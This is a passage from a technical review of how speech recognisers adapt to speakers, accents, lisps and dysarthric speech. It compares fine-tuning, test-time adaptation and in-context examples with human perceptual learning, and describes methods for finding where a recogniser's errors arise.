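Fine-tuning can take a lot of data. Nadrchal and colleagues used about 27 hours of the Czech teenager's speech. The other two methods can work with seconds or minutes of speech, which makes them closer to what listeners do. With any of the three, though, a lower error rate does not show that the system has learned the person's pronunciation, because it may have adjusted to the microphone or background noise, or used helpful words from the examples.

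### Retuning a phoneme in a neural network

Some of the most direct comparisons with human retuning used fine-tuning. In *Visualizing Phoneme Category Adaptation in Deep Neural Networks*, Scharenborg, Tiesmeyer and colleagues (2018) trained a network on about 64 hours of Dutch read aloud to label each frame with one of 39 sounds. They then fine-tuned copies of it on 200 words that a Dutch woman had recorded for a listening experiment. Forty ended in /l/, 40 in /r/, and the rest contained neither sound.

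Scharenborg and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a network. In the first copy's recordings, a blend of /l/ and /r/ replaced each final /l/ and was labelled /l/. In the second copy's recordings, the blend replaced each final /r/ and was labelled /r/. The third copy's recordings were all normal. The third copy labelled the blend /l/ 47% of the time and /r/ 9% of the time. The first labelled it /l/ 81.5% of the time, and the second labelled it /r/ 89% of the time. Listeners' boundaries between /l/ and /r/ shift in the same directions, but the networks' shifts were almost inevitable because the researchers tested the networks on the recordings used for fine-tuning.

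Ni, Hasegawa-Johnson and Scharenborg (2019), in *The Time-Course of Phoneme Category Adaptation in Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the experiment with separate test words. They added the training words in groups of about 20, with four blends in each group. The network labelled the blend as /r/ about half the time before fine-tuning, and more than 85% of the time after one group of words with the blend labelled /r/. That was only about 10% higher than for a network fine-tuned on the woman's normal speech, so most of the rise came from adapting to her voice or the recording conditions.

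The evidence is clearer in the other direction. At first the network never labelled the blend as /l/, but after a single pass through one group of words it did so nearly half the time.

Ni and colleagues note that listeners need 10 to 15 examples to adjust to such a blend, while the network needed four. They warn that the numbers are hard to compare because how fast a network learns depends on its settings. In the main experiment, the network went through the same words 30 times.

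The fine-tuning words contained no normal /l/, and fine-tuning also made the networks worse at recognising that sound. After the 2018 network learned to label the blend as /l/, it labelled none of the woman's normal /l/ sounds correctly and labelled most of them as a vowel. The 2019 network recognised fewer than half of them after fine-tuning on one group of words, and got worse with more training.

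Scharenborg and colleagues concluded that retuning had changed the network's representations as well as its final decisions. For each layer, they divided the blend's average distance from /l/ by its average distance from /r/. In the last hidden layer, the ratio was 1.03 for the network trained on normal speech and 1.28 for the one trained to call the blend /r/, so the blend had moved towards /r/. For the network trained to call it /l/, the ratio was 1.00, barely different from 1.03.

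In all these experiments, the researchers told the network which phoneme each blend stood for. Listeners infer this from the word, but the networks had no vocabulary and so could not. *The representation of speech and its processing in the human brain* (2019), an overview of this work, accurately describes the networks as learning from "a few labelled examples". The experiments show what a network can do with the label, but not whether it could infer the label from a word.

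Newer networks do take context into account. *Human-like Linguistic Biases in Neural Speech Models* (2024) reports that wav2vec 2.0, when trained on English, tended to classify an ambiguous sound as the phoneme more likely to follow the preceding consonant. But this context was within one clip, and the study did not test whether exposure to a speaker changed how the model classified later sounds.

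### Learning without transcripts

Test-time adaptation needs something to replace the correct transcript. Many methods use the recogniser's own uncertainty, which they measure as entropy:

H = −Σ P(Y | X) × log₂ P(Y | X), over every possible transcript Y.

Suppose a speaker lisps the word "sick", and a recogniser gives "sick" a probability of 60% and "thick" 40%. The entropy is 0.97 bits. The software changes the recogniser's weights slightly to reduce the entropy, which would be 0.47 bits if the probabilities were 90% and 10%. If "thick" had started at 60%, the same procedure would have made the recogniser more certain of the wrong word. The method therefore depends on the first guess being right more often than not, much like Moulin-Frier and Arbib's model of accent learning.

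An encoder-decoder can write far too many transcripts to add up, so the software has to estimate the entropy from a sample. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Entropy Minimization in Test-Time Adaptation for Autoregressive Models*, derived how it changes with the weights:

∇H = E[Ĥ(Y) × ∇log P(Y | X)] + E[∇Ĥ(Y)]

Here Ĥ(Y) is the decoder's uncertainty (entropy) summed over the steps of a sampled transcript, ∇ is the direction of steepest increase, and E is an average over samples. The software moves the weights in the opposite direction, so the first term makes transcripts more probable if the decoder was relatively certain when generating them, and the second makes the decoder more certain at each step. Earlier methods for speech used only the second term, which is not enough to minimise the entropy correctly.

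Huang and colleagues applied this to Whisper Base, with 16 candidate transcripts and ten small updates for each clip. On L2-ARCTIC, the collection of English read by non-native speakers, the average WER fell from 19.4% to 16.2%. Part of this gain did not require adaptation, because the best version took its candidates from a beam search, which also improves accuracy on its own. Huang and colleagues tested beam search without changing any weights on two accents, Korean and Spanish, and it produced about two-fifths of the improvement for those accents.

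Confident mistakes are a bigger problem. *Boosting ASR Robustness via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning with Audio-Text Semantic Rewards* (Fang, Xie and Liu, 2026) tested Whisper Tiny on the 100 noisy clips where it was most confident. Its WER was 84%, and adapting the model with an older entropy method raised this to 122%. Fang and colleagues instead used a separate model to score how well each candidate transcript matched the audio, then used the scores to update Whisper, which lowered the WER to 45%.

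On L2-ARCTIC, their method reduced Whisper Tiny's WER from 32.1% to 28.2%, while the older method raised it slightly, to 32.6%. With their method, WER fell by almost 10 points for Arabic speakers but rose slightly for Korean speakers.

The updates make the recogniser more robust, but both teams restored the original weights after every clip, so their systems would do no better on a speaker's fiftieth sentence than if it had been the first.

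In *SLM-TTA*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a similar method on Phi-4-Multimodal, a speech-language model from Microsoft, and restored the original weights after every five clips. The WER in noise fell from 5.83% to 4.99%. This was the best result from 24 combinations of settings compared on the same test recordings, so the gain on new recordings might be smaller. The study tested noise and echo but not accents.

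Other methods carry what they learn from one clip to the next. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes several, including one designed to stop a recogniser's output from collapsing as updates accumulate. *E-BATS* (2025) keeps a moving average of its earlier adjustments, and its developers tested it on four collections of noisy speech. Background noise often stays the same from clip to clip, so a system could improve on such a test without learning anything about the speaker.

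The published test closest to a listener's situation may be in *Robust Unsupervised Adaptation of a Speech Recogniser Using Entropy Minimisation* (van Dalen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The recogniser received one minute of untranscribed speech from each of 100 new speakers and was then tested on other recordings of that speaker. Its average WER was 19.4%, compared with 24.4% for an ordinary recogniser.

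Only part of this difference came from the minute of speech. Van Dalen and colleagues gave their recogniser a "speaker code", a list of 1,024 numbers that could be adjusted for each person. Training with these codes lowered the WER to 22.2% even when the code was set to zero for a new speaker. Adjusting the code using a minute of the speaker's speech therefore removed a further 2.8 points, or about 13% of the remaining errors.

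To limit the effect of wrong guesses, the software used its five best transcripts of each clip. This worked better than using only the top one, whether the software adjusted the speaker code, small add-on matrices in the encoder, or both. Van Dalen and colleagues also mixed one type of noise or music into all of a speaker's recordings, including the test recordings. The recogniser could therefore have adapted to the background as well as the voice. A test with the same background and a different speaker would help to separate the two effects.

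### Two ways to show examples

In-context adaptation relies on the decoder's ability to use whatever is already in its input. Suppose a developer has two recordings of a speaker with a lisp, "the bus is late" and "pass the salt", and wants to transcribe a new clip of "six thin sisters sang". In the interleaved layout, each example comes with its transcript:

1. The model receives the audio of "the bus is late", followed by the correct text.
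2. It receives the audio of "pass the salt", followed by the correct text.
3. It receives the new clip and writes the transcript.

The collated layout keeps all the audio together:

1. Software joins the two examples and the new clip into one long recording, and the encoder processes it.
2. The software gives the decoder the correct text of both examples, as if the decoder had already written it.
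3. The decoder continues from there, which means transcribing the new clip.

With example recordings x₁ to x_k, their transcripts y₁ to y_k and a new clip x, Meng and colleagues write the two layouts as follows, where Enc and Dec are the encoder and decoder:

interleaved: y = Dec([Enc(x₁); y₁; …; Enc(x_k); y_k; Enc(x)])

collated: y = Dec(Enc([x₁; …; x_k; x]), [y₁; …; y_k])

The collated formula is for models such as Whisper. For speech-language models, the audio and text go into the decoder as one sequence.

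Any encoder-decoder can use the collated layout, though its maximum audio length limits the number of examples. Whisper's 30-second limit leaves room for four sentences from L2-ARCTIC. The interleaved layout needs a decoder that can process alternating sound and text. Canary-Qwen and Qwen3-ASR showed no adaptation with the interleaved layout, even though both contain an LLM. The two models that did adapt needed a carefully worded prompt.

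Meng and colleagues first checked that the models could use examples. When the example was the test clip itself with its correct transcript, WERs fell to between 0.1% and 2.2%, so the models could copy an answer. Using one random clip from another speaker as the example changed the WER by no more than 0.1 points in five of the six models and lowered Whisper's from 7.8% to 7.3%.

### What twelve examples changed

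In *In-Context Learning Boosts Speech Recognition via Human-like Adaptation*, Roll, Graham and colleagues (2025) gave Phi-4-Multimodal up to 12 interleaved examples, about 50 seconds in total, and tested it on 36 speakers from three collections of English read aloud. Average WER fell from 6.1% to 4.9%, a relative reduction of 19.7%.

| Collection | Speakers | No examples | 1 example | 12 examples |
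|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMU ARCTIC: American and some other accents | 15 | 2.5% | 2.7% | 1.6% |
| L2-ARCTIC: non-native speakers | 14 | 6.5% | 10.5% | 6.2% |
| Hispanic-English Corpus: native Spanish speakers in the US | 7 | 12.7% | 9.5% | 9.3% |

One speaker in the Hispanic-English Corpus had a WER of 63.9% without examples and 41.0% with 12 examples. This drop accounts for more than half of the total reduction across all 36 speakers. Without this speaker, the average WER falls from 4.4% to 3.8%, a relative reduction of 13%, and the average for the other six speakers in the corpus hardly changes, from 4.2% to 4.0%.

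The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. With 12 examples, the WER fell for 31 of the 36 speakers. The five exceptions came from all three collections, and one speaker's WER rose from 4.6% to 7.6%.

Twelve examples lowered the WER for non-native speakers in L2-ARCTIC by only 0.3 points. For the Mandarin speakers among them, it rose from 7.4% to 7.7%, which Roll and colleagues consider within the expected noise. A single example raised the WER for the whole non-native group to 10.5%, and they suggest this happened because the model had not yet adapted to the unfamiliar format. Putting "Transcription:" before each answer lowered the WER on L2-ARCTIC by up to 0.9 points, three times as much as the 12 examples did.

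Speakers with American accents in CMU ARCTIC, by contrast, had a relative reduction of 22%. This is hard to explain as learning an unfamiliar accent, because Phi-4-Multimodal had almost certainly processed many American voices in its two million hours of training speech. The model may have learned from the examples how the collection's transcripts were written. Roll and colleagues removed capitals and punctuation before scoring but did not convert numbers or unify spellings, so a model that learned to write "twelve" instead of "12" would have made fewer errors.

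### Whether the adaptation is human-like

Roll and colleagues call the adaptation "human-like" partly because most of the gain came within the first 25 to 30 seconds of examples. Listeners also improve fastest at the beginning. This similarity is weak evidence that the model and listeners learn in the same way, because many other learning processes follow the same pattern, including practice at a task and the weighted averages in the ideal adapter account.

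They also compared examples from the test speaker with examples from someone else in the same accent group:

| Number of examples | Same speaker | Different speaker |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 5.6% | 5.7% |
| 4–6 | 4.5% | 5.6% |
| 7–9 | 4.6% | 4.5% |
| 10–12 | 4.5% | 4.3% |

Roll and colleagues suggest that the model learns first about the individual and then about the accent, which would explain why the speaker's own voice helped only with four to six examples. The advantage might also come from unstable output. With two, three, four, five and six examples, the WER for Korean speakers was 14.9%, 4.5%, 14.9%, 15.2% and 4.3%. These jumps look more like the effect of an occasional runaway transcript than gradual learning. Without confidence intervals for the differences between the two conditions, the evidence for separate stages is weak.

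Meng and colleagues used more informative controls. They chose four examples either at random or for their similarity to the test sentence, and took them from the same speaker or from other speakers. They measured lexical similarity by shared words, ignoring very common words and giving more weight to rare ones, and phonetic similarity by shared sequences of three phonemes. Only the check on copying used examples with the same text as the test sentence.

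Sentences with similar words from the same speaker helped most, and sentences with similar phonemes were nearly as good. Random sentences from other people did not help consistently. The table gives the results on L2-ARCTIC when all the examples came from the test speaker:

| Model and layout | No examples | Random | Similar words, chosen from first transcript | Similar words, chosen from correct transcript |
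|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, collated | 7.8% | 6.7% | 6.0% | 5.1% |
| Canary, collated | 6.8% | 6.1% | 5.5% | 5.0% |
| Canary-Qwen, collated | 6.7% | 6.2% | 5.5% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3-ASR, collated | 6.0% | 5.6% | 5.0% | 4.5% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal, collated | 6.7% | 5.7% | 5.4% | 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, collated | 5.5% | 5.1% | 4.5% | 4.1% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal, interleaved | 6.7% | 6.1% | 5.9% | 5.3% |
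| Qwen2.5-Omni, interleaved | 5.5% | 4.4% | 4.2% | 3.7% |

The last column is an "oracle" result, because the software used the correct transcript of the test clip to find examples. Someone using a recogniser would not have that transcript. Meng and colleagues report an oracle gain of up to 30%, though the gain for Whisper is 35% in the published figures. In the more realistic version, the recogniser transcribed the clip once, looked for examples with similar words and then transcribed the clip again. This reduced WERs by up to 23%.

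Random clips from the same speaker reduced the error rate by 0.4 to 1.1 points in the collated layout, or 27% to 48% of the oracle gain, depending on the model. This is probably an upper limit on how much these models learned about the voice in general, because the examples also had the same microphone and room, and could reveal how the transcripts were written.

The rest of the gain depended on choosing similar sentences. If the test sentence contains a rare name, an example with the same name makes the name easier to guess, whoever says it. An example from the same speaker also shows how that person pronounces the name, which may be why similar sentences helped more when they came from the same speaker. Choosing examples by phonetic similarity doesn't separate these two effects, because sentences that share sequences of phonemes often share words too.

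Choosing examples by their wording can also reduce errors substantially. *TICL* (Zheng, Yegorova and Hasegawa-Johnson, 2025) used Whisper to make a first transcript, then searched a collection for sentences with similar text. With four such examples, Phi-4-Multimodal's WER on L2-ARCTIC fell from 8.5% to 2.6%. On a different collection, choosing examples by content worked better than choosing them by voice similarity.

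The L2-ARCTIC result may be inflated. The speakers in that collection read the same sentences, and Zheng and colleagues do not mention excluding other people's recordings of the test sentence. If those recordings were among the examples, the model could have copied the answer from them. Meng and colleagues, who excluded such recordings, got no lower than 4.6% with the same model.

The gains are also less reliable outside L2-ARCTIC. Meng and colleagues found that random clips from the same speaker helped less on LibriSpeech, although similar sentences still cut the WER by at least 20% in the collated layout. On spontaneous speech in meetings, most models improved less, and Phi-4-Multimodal failed in the interleaved layout because it copied text from the examples.

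The models also had more help than most listeners get, because every example came with a correct transcript, even when the software chose the examples based on the recogniser's first attempt. The transcripts correctly give words that the model would have got wrong, which may be the most useful ones to learn from. Listeners to an unfamiliar accent usually have to infer the words from vocabulary and context. A fairer comparison would give listeners subtitles during the examples. Roll and colleagues suggest that future work could let the model transcribe its own examples.

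In-context adaptation resembles human adaptation in that a short exposure to a speaker improves recognition without retraining. The controls suggest that much of the largest gains came from how predictable the words were. Neither team tested whether a model could learn an accent from untranscribed speech and apply it to new words.

### An experiment that could decide the matter

A better test would use an invented accent, since a recogniser may already have trained on any real one. Maye and colleagues' accent, in which "witch" became "wetch", is a good model. A synthesiser could lower certain vowels for half the listeners and raise them for the other half. The test would then include both lowered and raised vowels, to distinguish learning the accent from becoming more tolerant of odd sounds in general.

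The exposure phase would use about 100 sentences from one talker, without transcripts. Most of the altered words should not be real words, so that vocabulary and context show which words she meant. A control group would hear her say the same sentences without the accent, to account for practice and familiarity with her voice.

The recognisers would get the same clips in the same order as the listeners. A system that uses test-time adaptation would keep its updated weights throughout the exposure phase. One that uses in-context adaptation would transcribe the exposure clips and add its own transcripts, including any mistakes, to its input. Whisper's input could fit only about four short sentences at a time, so the researchers should also test listeners after four sentences.

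The test words should contain the altered vowels but must not appear in the exposure sentences. The sentences around them should give few clues to what they are, as in "She wrote down the word witch". A system that had only learned which words were likely would then gain nothing from the accented exposure. The researchers should keep the recogniser's weights and examples fixed during the test. Listeners may keep adapting as they hear more speech, so the test should be short.

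A second talker, Beth, would show whether the learning was specific to Anna. Eisner and McQueen found that listeners' retuning of /f/ and /s/ often was. Beth would say some test words with the accent and others normally. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Test speech | WER after Anna's normal speech | WER after Anna's accented speech | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, with the accent | 40% | 28% | 12 points |
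| Beth, with the accent | 40% | 36% | 4 points |
| Beth, without the accent | 5% | 5% | 0 points |

Here the exposure improved recognition by 12 points for Anna and 4 for Beth, so 8 points of Anna's improvement were specific to her. If Beth's normal speech had become harder to recognise, the system would have applied the accent to someone who didn't have it. A further test of Anna's normal speech would detect the kind of forgetting that Scharenborg and colleagues found.

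The whole experiment should use several pairs of voices, with each voice taking both roles, because retuning varies so much between talkers.

Finally, the researchers should repeat the exposure phase with correct transcripts for the recognisers and subtitles for a new group of listeners. If a recogniser improved on new words only with the transcripts, while people improved without subtitles, its weakness would be in working out what the speaker meant. If it failed to improve even with the transcripts, it would be unable to generalise from them to new words. If it closed a similar share of the gap without transcripts as people did without subtitles, and showed the same limits across talkers, "human-like adaptation" would be a fair description.

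## Finding the cause of a failure

If a speaker with a lisp says "sick" and a recogniser outputs "thick", the encoder may have lost a slight difference between the lisped /s/ and a normal /θ/ that a listener would have noticed. The difference may instead have reached the decoder, which output "thick" because it scored that word as more likely in the sentence. The transcript is the same in both cases, but retraining the decoder would help only in the second.

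The error may also occur because the recogniser's architecture cannot handle the timing of the speech, or because its training data contained no similar speech. More than one cause can contribute to the same error.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The encoder lost the information | Try to read phonemes from each encoder layer | Listeners can identify the phonemes, but no layer reveals them |
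| The decoder's expectations overrode the sound | Score the intended transcript and the recogniser's transcript, with and without the audio | The audio favours the intended words |
| The architecture cannot handle the timing | Change the timing but keep the words and voice the same | Errors depend on the timing, even after training on it |
| The training data lacked such speech | Train on one distortion and test on another | Errors fall on the new distortion too |

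Before running these tests, a researcher should check the software around the model. Mansoor and colleagues found that a dictation system using a Qwen model left out 32.2% of whispered words. When they relaxed the settings of the speech detector that ran before the model, the figure fell to 5.7%.

### What the encoder keeps

Researchers test whether an encoder preserves phonemes by training classifiers, called probes, on its layers, as Pouw and colleagues did for /n/ and /m/. *Analyzing Phonetic and Graphemic Representations in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition* (Belinkov, Ali and Glass, 2019) compared how well a recogniser represented phonemes, letters and articulatory features.

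*Analyzing Speech Condition Effects in Dysarthric ASR* (Muthu, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) probed Whisper-small on three versions of the same Mandarin sentences: original recordings by people with dysarthria, synthetic copies that imitated each speaker, and synthetic copies in a neutral voice.

| Version | Probe's phoneme error rate at the last encoder layer | Whisper's character error rate |
|---|---|---|
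| Speakers with dysarthria | 66% | 90.0% |
| Synthetic imitation | 26% | 36.5% |
| Neutral synthetic voice | 4% | 29.6% |

With the neutral voice, the probe got nearly every phoneme right, but Whisper got almost 30% of characters wrong. Most of those errors must come from later steps, such as choosing between characters that sound alike. With dysarthric speech, the probe got two-thirds of the phonemes wrong, so a better decoder alone would probably not be enough.

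A probe can have a high error rate even if the encoder lost nothing. The phonemes may never have been clear in the recording, or the probe may have had too little training data. *Phoneme-identity depth profiles do not reliably predict LoRA placement for dysarthric ASR* (Muller and Roberts, 2026) reports that training the probe on 5.4 times as many recordings cut its error rate at Whisper-small's last layer by 9.15 points. For Qwen3-ASR, the error rate fell by only 2.25 points. With the smaller training set, Whisper's last layers would have seemed to lose much more phoneme information than they did.

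Tests of lisped speech need a further control, because the speaker may pronounce /s/ as a perfect /θ/, in which case an encoder that represents /θ/ has lost nothing. The control is to record the same person saying both "sick" and "thick" and test whether listeners and a probe can tell the two words apart. If listeners can but the probe cannot at any layer, the encoder has probably lost the difference.

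Encoders seem to keep information about timing. *How Much Prosody Does Your ASR Encoder Already Know* tested whether measurements of pitch, speaking rate and pauses helped a program judge when a speaker had finished. They helped a lot when the program worked from raw audio, but much less once the audio had passed through even one encoder layer of either wav2vec2 or Whisper. Whisper failed to use vowel length as French listeners did, but this is probably not because its encoder discards all timing, though judging the end of a turn needs less detail than identifying a vowel.

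Information can also reach the end of a model without affecting its answer. *Where Does the Sound Go?* (2026) traced acoustic information through speech-language models and found that it was still present after the encoder, the projector and the language model's layers.

### Sounds that only a network confuses

A probe detects only the information it was designed to detect. Model metamers can show what information a network discards without researchers having to guess it in advance. They are sounds that produce nearly the same activity in a network as a real recording but may sound completely different to people. Feather and colleagues introduced them in 2019, in work described in MIT News' *Differences between deep neural networks and human perception* (2019). *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues,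 2023) tested them more widely.

They made each metamer in four steps:

1. Run a recording of a word through the network and store the activity f(x) at one stage.
2. Run white noise, x′, through the same network.
3. Adjust the noise repeatedly to reduce the distance ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖.
4. Check that the activity now matches closely and that the network classifies the noise as the original word.

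If the network discards only differences that people also ignore, listeners should still recognise the word in a metamer. Twenty listeners tried to identify the middle word of two-second clips from a list of 793, so guessing would be right about 0.13% of the time. For both speech networks, listeners' recognition fell sharply when the metamers came from later stages, and many of these clips sounded like noise.

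Adversarial training made the metamers easier for people to recognise. Developers using this method find tiny changes to a recording that make the network misclassify it, then train the network to classify the changed recording correctly. Training with random changes of the same size did not have this benefit. Even after adversarial training, people still could not recognise many late-stage metamers. Other networks often failed to recognise them too, which suggests that each network ignores some differences that other networks do not.

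These results show that the networks represent speech differently from people, but they don't show that this difference causes errors on lisps or accents. A network could classify a burst of noise as "bird" and still recognise "bird" in every accent. The networks also had to name only one word per clip, which is simpler than transcription.

In *The Psychometrics of Automatic Speech Recognition*, Weerts, Rosen and colleagues (2021) compared recognisers with people on a series of standard hearing tests. All the recognisers differed from people in their use of temporal fine structure (the regular repetition that gives a voice its pitch) and in spectral invariance (roughly, the ability to recognise speech from different parts of the frequency range).

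The newer and more accurate systems tended to be more like human listeners, which suggests that the differences between systems and people can be reduced. But newer systems usually differ from older ones in both design and training, so the trend does not show which of these mattered.

### Moving an accent inside the encoder

If an encoder represents an accent in a consistent way, it should be possible to correct for the accent by changing the vectors directly. Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Accent Adaptation in Large Audio Language Models*, tried this with Qwen2-Audio, whose encoder has 32 layers. For each accent, they subtracted the average vector for accented speech from the average for standard speech with the same text. Then they added the resulting direction v to the vectors h of new recordings at one layer:

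h_new = h + α × v / ‖v‖

The number α sets the size of the shift, and the model's weights stay the same. The test used new speakers and sentences. Shifts in layers 15 to 19 worked best, while shifts in the last layer greatly increased errors. The table gives word error rates (WERs) for four of the eight accents.

| Accent | Unchanged model | With the shift | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish | 26.7% | 6.8% | 9.3% |
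| Canadian | 37.3% | 3.5% | 32.6% |
| Arabic | 18.1% | 10.1% | 7.2% |
| Hindi | 14.3% | 10.2% | 7.8% |

The gains are probably much larger than they would be on ordinary recordings. Sun and colleagues chose half the test clips because the unchanged model had made errors on them. Almost any change to the model might correct some of those errors, so the experiment needs a control with shifts of the same size in random directions.

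The Canadian result is especially suspicious. Half of the clips had no errors, so an overall WER of 37.3% means a WER of roughly 75% on the rest. A Canadian accent is unlikely to cause that many errors. The model may instead have failed to follow the instruction to transcribe, and the shift may have corrected that.

Sun and colleagues conclude that accent information is concentrated in the middle layers, but their measure of sensitivity to accent was highest from layer 21 onwards. *Beyond Transcription* (Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues, 2025) also found that a probe identified four accents best at layer 22 of Whisper's encoder, where it was 97% accurate. The middle layers seem to be the best place to correct for an accent, even though accents are easier to detect in later layers.

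Muller and Roberts found a similar mismatch for dysarthric speech. They tried three rules for using phoneme probes to choose which layers to fine-tune, and none reliably identified the best ones. Developers can therefore use a probe to decide where to look for a problem, but they still have to test changes to different layers.

### Scoring the sound and the expectation

To test whether expectations overrode the sound, a researcher can compare two transcripts: A, which the speaker intended, and B, which the recogniser wrote. With X as the audio, Bayes' rule gives

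P(A | X) / P(B | X) = P(A) / P(B) × P(X | A) / P(X | B)

The left side is the ratio of the probabilities the recogniser gives to A and B when it has the audio, and P(A) / P(B) is the same ratio without the audio. Dividing the first by the second gives the effect of the audio. A result above 1 means the audio raised the probability of the intended transcript relative to the wrong one, and a result below 1 means the audio lowered it.

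Suppose a speaker with a mild lisp says "The baby was sick" and "That sauce is sick", where the second "sick" is slang for excellent. The recogniser writes "thick" both times. With invented probabilities for the last word:

| | "The baby was sick" | "That sauce is sick" |
|---|---|---|
| Without audio: "sick" / "thick" | 2% / 0.1% = 20 | 0.1% / 5% = 0.02 |
| With audio: "sick" / "thick" | 30% / 60% = 0.5 | 20% / 80% = 0.25 |
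| Effect of the audio | 0.5 / 20 = 0.025 | 0.25 / 0.02 = 12.5 |

In the baby example, context favoured "sick" by 20 to 1, but the audio favoured "thick" by 40 to 1, so the researcher should look for the cause in the speaker's pronunciation or the encoder. In the sauce example, the audio favoured "sick" by 12.5 to 1, but this was outweighed by the recogniser's prior probabilities, which favoured "thick" by 50 to 1.

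If the effect of the audio is close to 1, the encoder's output barely distinguishes the two words. *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) explains that the language model's prior probabilities then determine the answer. The decoder may appear not to have used the audio when in fact the encoder's output contained little information for telling the words apart.

Muller and Roberts may have caused this kind of failure by accident. They fine-tuned the lowest third of Qwen3-ASR's encoder layers on English dysarthric speech, which raised the model's character error rate by 9.9 points. Some outputs were fluent sentences typical of the training collection but unrelated to the audio. The decoder's weights had not changed, so the problem must have started in the encoder.

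The score without audio is hard to measure for a model such as Whisper, whose decoder always needs input from the encoder. A researcher can replace the audio with silence or noise, but Whisper sometimes invents text in response to either. The result is more reliable if several substitutes give similar scores.

Encoders can also be biased toward likely words. Glazer and colleagues synthesised 700 sentences in which an unlikely word replaced a similar-sounding one, such as "white lice" for "white rice". Whisper large-v3 wrote the more likely word in 153 sentences, and Qwen2-Audio did so in 251. Both models use the same encoder, so the difference must come from their later parts.

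They then disturbed one component at a time by mixing in the activity it produces when the model hears white noise. Of Whisper's 153 errors, 130 could be corrected by disturbing an encoder component and 126 by disturbing a decoder component. This suggests that some of the bias towards likely words was already in the encoder. However, trying many components on each sentence makes it easier to find one that works, so these counts may exaggerate the roles of the encoder and decoder.

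The effect of the audio in the scoring test therefore includes any expectations the encoder has added. Cutting "sick" out of the sentence and scoring it alone would help separate the effect of the sound itself from those expectations.

Counting the types of error can also help. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, tested three sizes of Whisper on 511 recordings of Indian-accented English:

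| Whisper version | WER | Substituted words | Inserted words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 17.6% | 12.9% | 3.2% |
| Medium | 13.2% | 10.0% | 1.5% |
| Large-v3 | 19.0% | 8.3% | 9.6% |

The largest model had the highest word error rate (WER) but made the fewest substitutions. Its main problem was inserting words, often by repeating a phrase over and over. All five speech-language models in the study had insertion rates below 3.1% on the same recordings, so a more powerful language model does not necessarily insert more words.

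### Separating silence from speed

To find out whether compression or silence causes the errors on repackaged speech, a researcher should test each change alone and both together, using the same sentences and voice.

Ginjala and colleagues tested silence without compression. They inserted one silence at a random point in each recording, lasting 25%, 50% or 75% of the recording's length. This barely affected Qwen3-ASR and Canary-Qwen, but Whisper's errors rose almost in proportion to the length of the silence. So some current designs can handle one long silence, though this is easier to ignore than several short ones every second.

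The effect also depended on the speaker's accent. With the shortest silence, Whisper-small's WER became 4.2 times as high for African-accented speakers but barely changed for Canadians. A timing test with only one accent could miss this difference.

Compressing speech in time may cause a different problem by fitting several phonemes into one encoder step. Muller and Roberts found that Qwen3-ASR's encoder produces one vector about every 77 milliseconds, while Whisper-small's produces one every 20 milliseconds. In their Mandarin recordings, the median phoneme lasted 80 milliseconds, and 49.4% of phonemes were shorter than one Qwen3-ASR step. With threefold compression, each step would cover nearly three phonemes of median length.

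One vector can represent several phonemes, so Qwen3-ASR will not necessarily fail on sped-up speech. It was the most robust model in Ginjala and colleagues' tests, though they did not vary the speed of speech. A researcher could speed up the same recordings by different amounts and check whether errors rise suddenly once several phonemes share a vector.

*Parallels and divergences in spoken word recognition* (2022) reports that a neural network designed to model human speech recognition responded much as people do when the speed changed, but differently from people when the speaker changed.

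### Training on distorted speech

In *Data Augmentation with Locally-Time Reversed Speech for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Ng and Lee (2021) added recordings with short reversed segments to the training data for four speech collections. They compared this with two common methods: speed perturbation, which adds slightly faster and slower copies, and SpecAugment, which hides and warps parts of the spectrogram. The table gives error rates on normal speech. The reversed segments used in training were 25 and 30 milliseconds long.

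| Test collection and measure | Normal speech only | With reversed speech | With speed changes | With SpecAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIMIT, read English (PER) | 18.1% | 17.9% | 17.3% | 18.8% |
| WSJ, read English (WER) | 4.5% | 4.3% | 3.9% | 4.3% |
| Aishell, read Mandarin (CER) | 7.4% | 6.5% | 5.9% | 7.0% |
| TED-LIUM 2, English talks (WER) | 8.4% | 8.1% | 7.7% | 7.5% |

Training with reversed speech helped on all four collections, but training with speed changes helped more. Both methods tripled the training material, which may account for some of the gain. Ng and Lee tested the retrained systems only on normal speech, so their results don't show whether the training helped with any other distortion.

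More recent studies suggest that such training transfers only partly. *EchoDistill* (2026) describes training Qwen2.5-Omni to cope with noise. The model's accuracy on audio tasks rose by 6 percentage points in the loudest noise, but the average gain with new types of noise was 0.81 points. Accuracy fell by 0.47 points across 15 other distortions, including echo, filtering and clipping.

*TransferBreaker* (2026) reports more transfer. It tested three recognisers, fine-tuned to resist adversarial audio, on Polish speech with background chatter. The chatter raised their WERs by 1.2 to 3.9 points, compared with 3.3 to 10.4 points for versions with ordinary fine-tuning. However, the protected Whisper-Medium had a higher WER than the ordinary version on clean speech (12.0% against 9.6%) and a slightly higher one with chatter (13.2% against 12.9%). On speech compressed as in a phone call, all three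 protected recognisers had lower WERs than the ordinary versions.

Transfer can also work better in one direction than the other. *Acoustic domain shift in spoken language identification* (2026) found this in systems that identify which language someone is speaking. Training on varied conditions helped more than methods designed to make the systems insensitive to differences between conditions, but some distortions remained difficult even after varied training.

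Training seems to transfer better between people with the same disorder. *Cross-Learning Fine-Tuning Strategy for Dysarthric Speech Recognition Via CDSD database* (Xiao, Peng and Zhang, 2025) reports that fine-tuning on several dysarthric speakers could reduce WER by up to 13.15% compared with fine-tuning on the target speaker alone. *Idiosyncratic Versus Normative Modeling of Atypical Speech Recognition* (2025) reports that a personalised recogniser worked better when developers started from a model already trained on other dysarthric speakers.

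In that study, fine-tuning only the language model helped very little, while fine-tuning the encoder helped much more. Comparing these gains is another way to locate a problem, and here the difference suggests that the problem is in the encoder.

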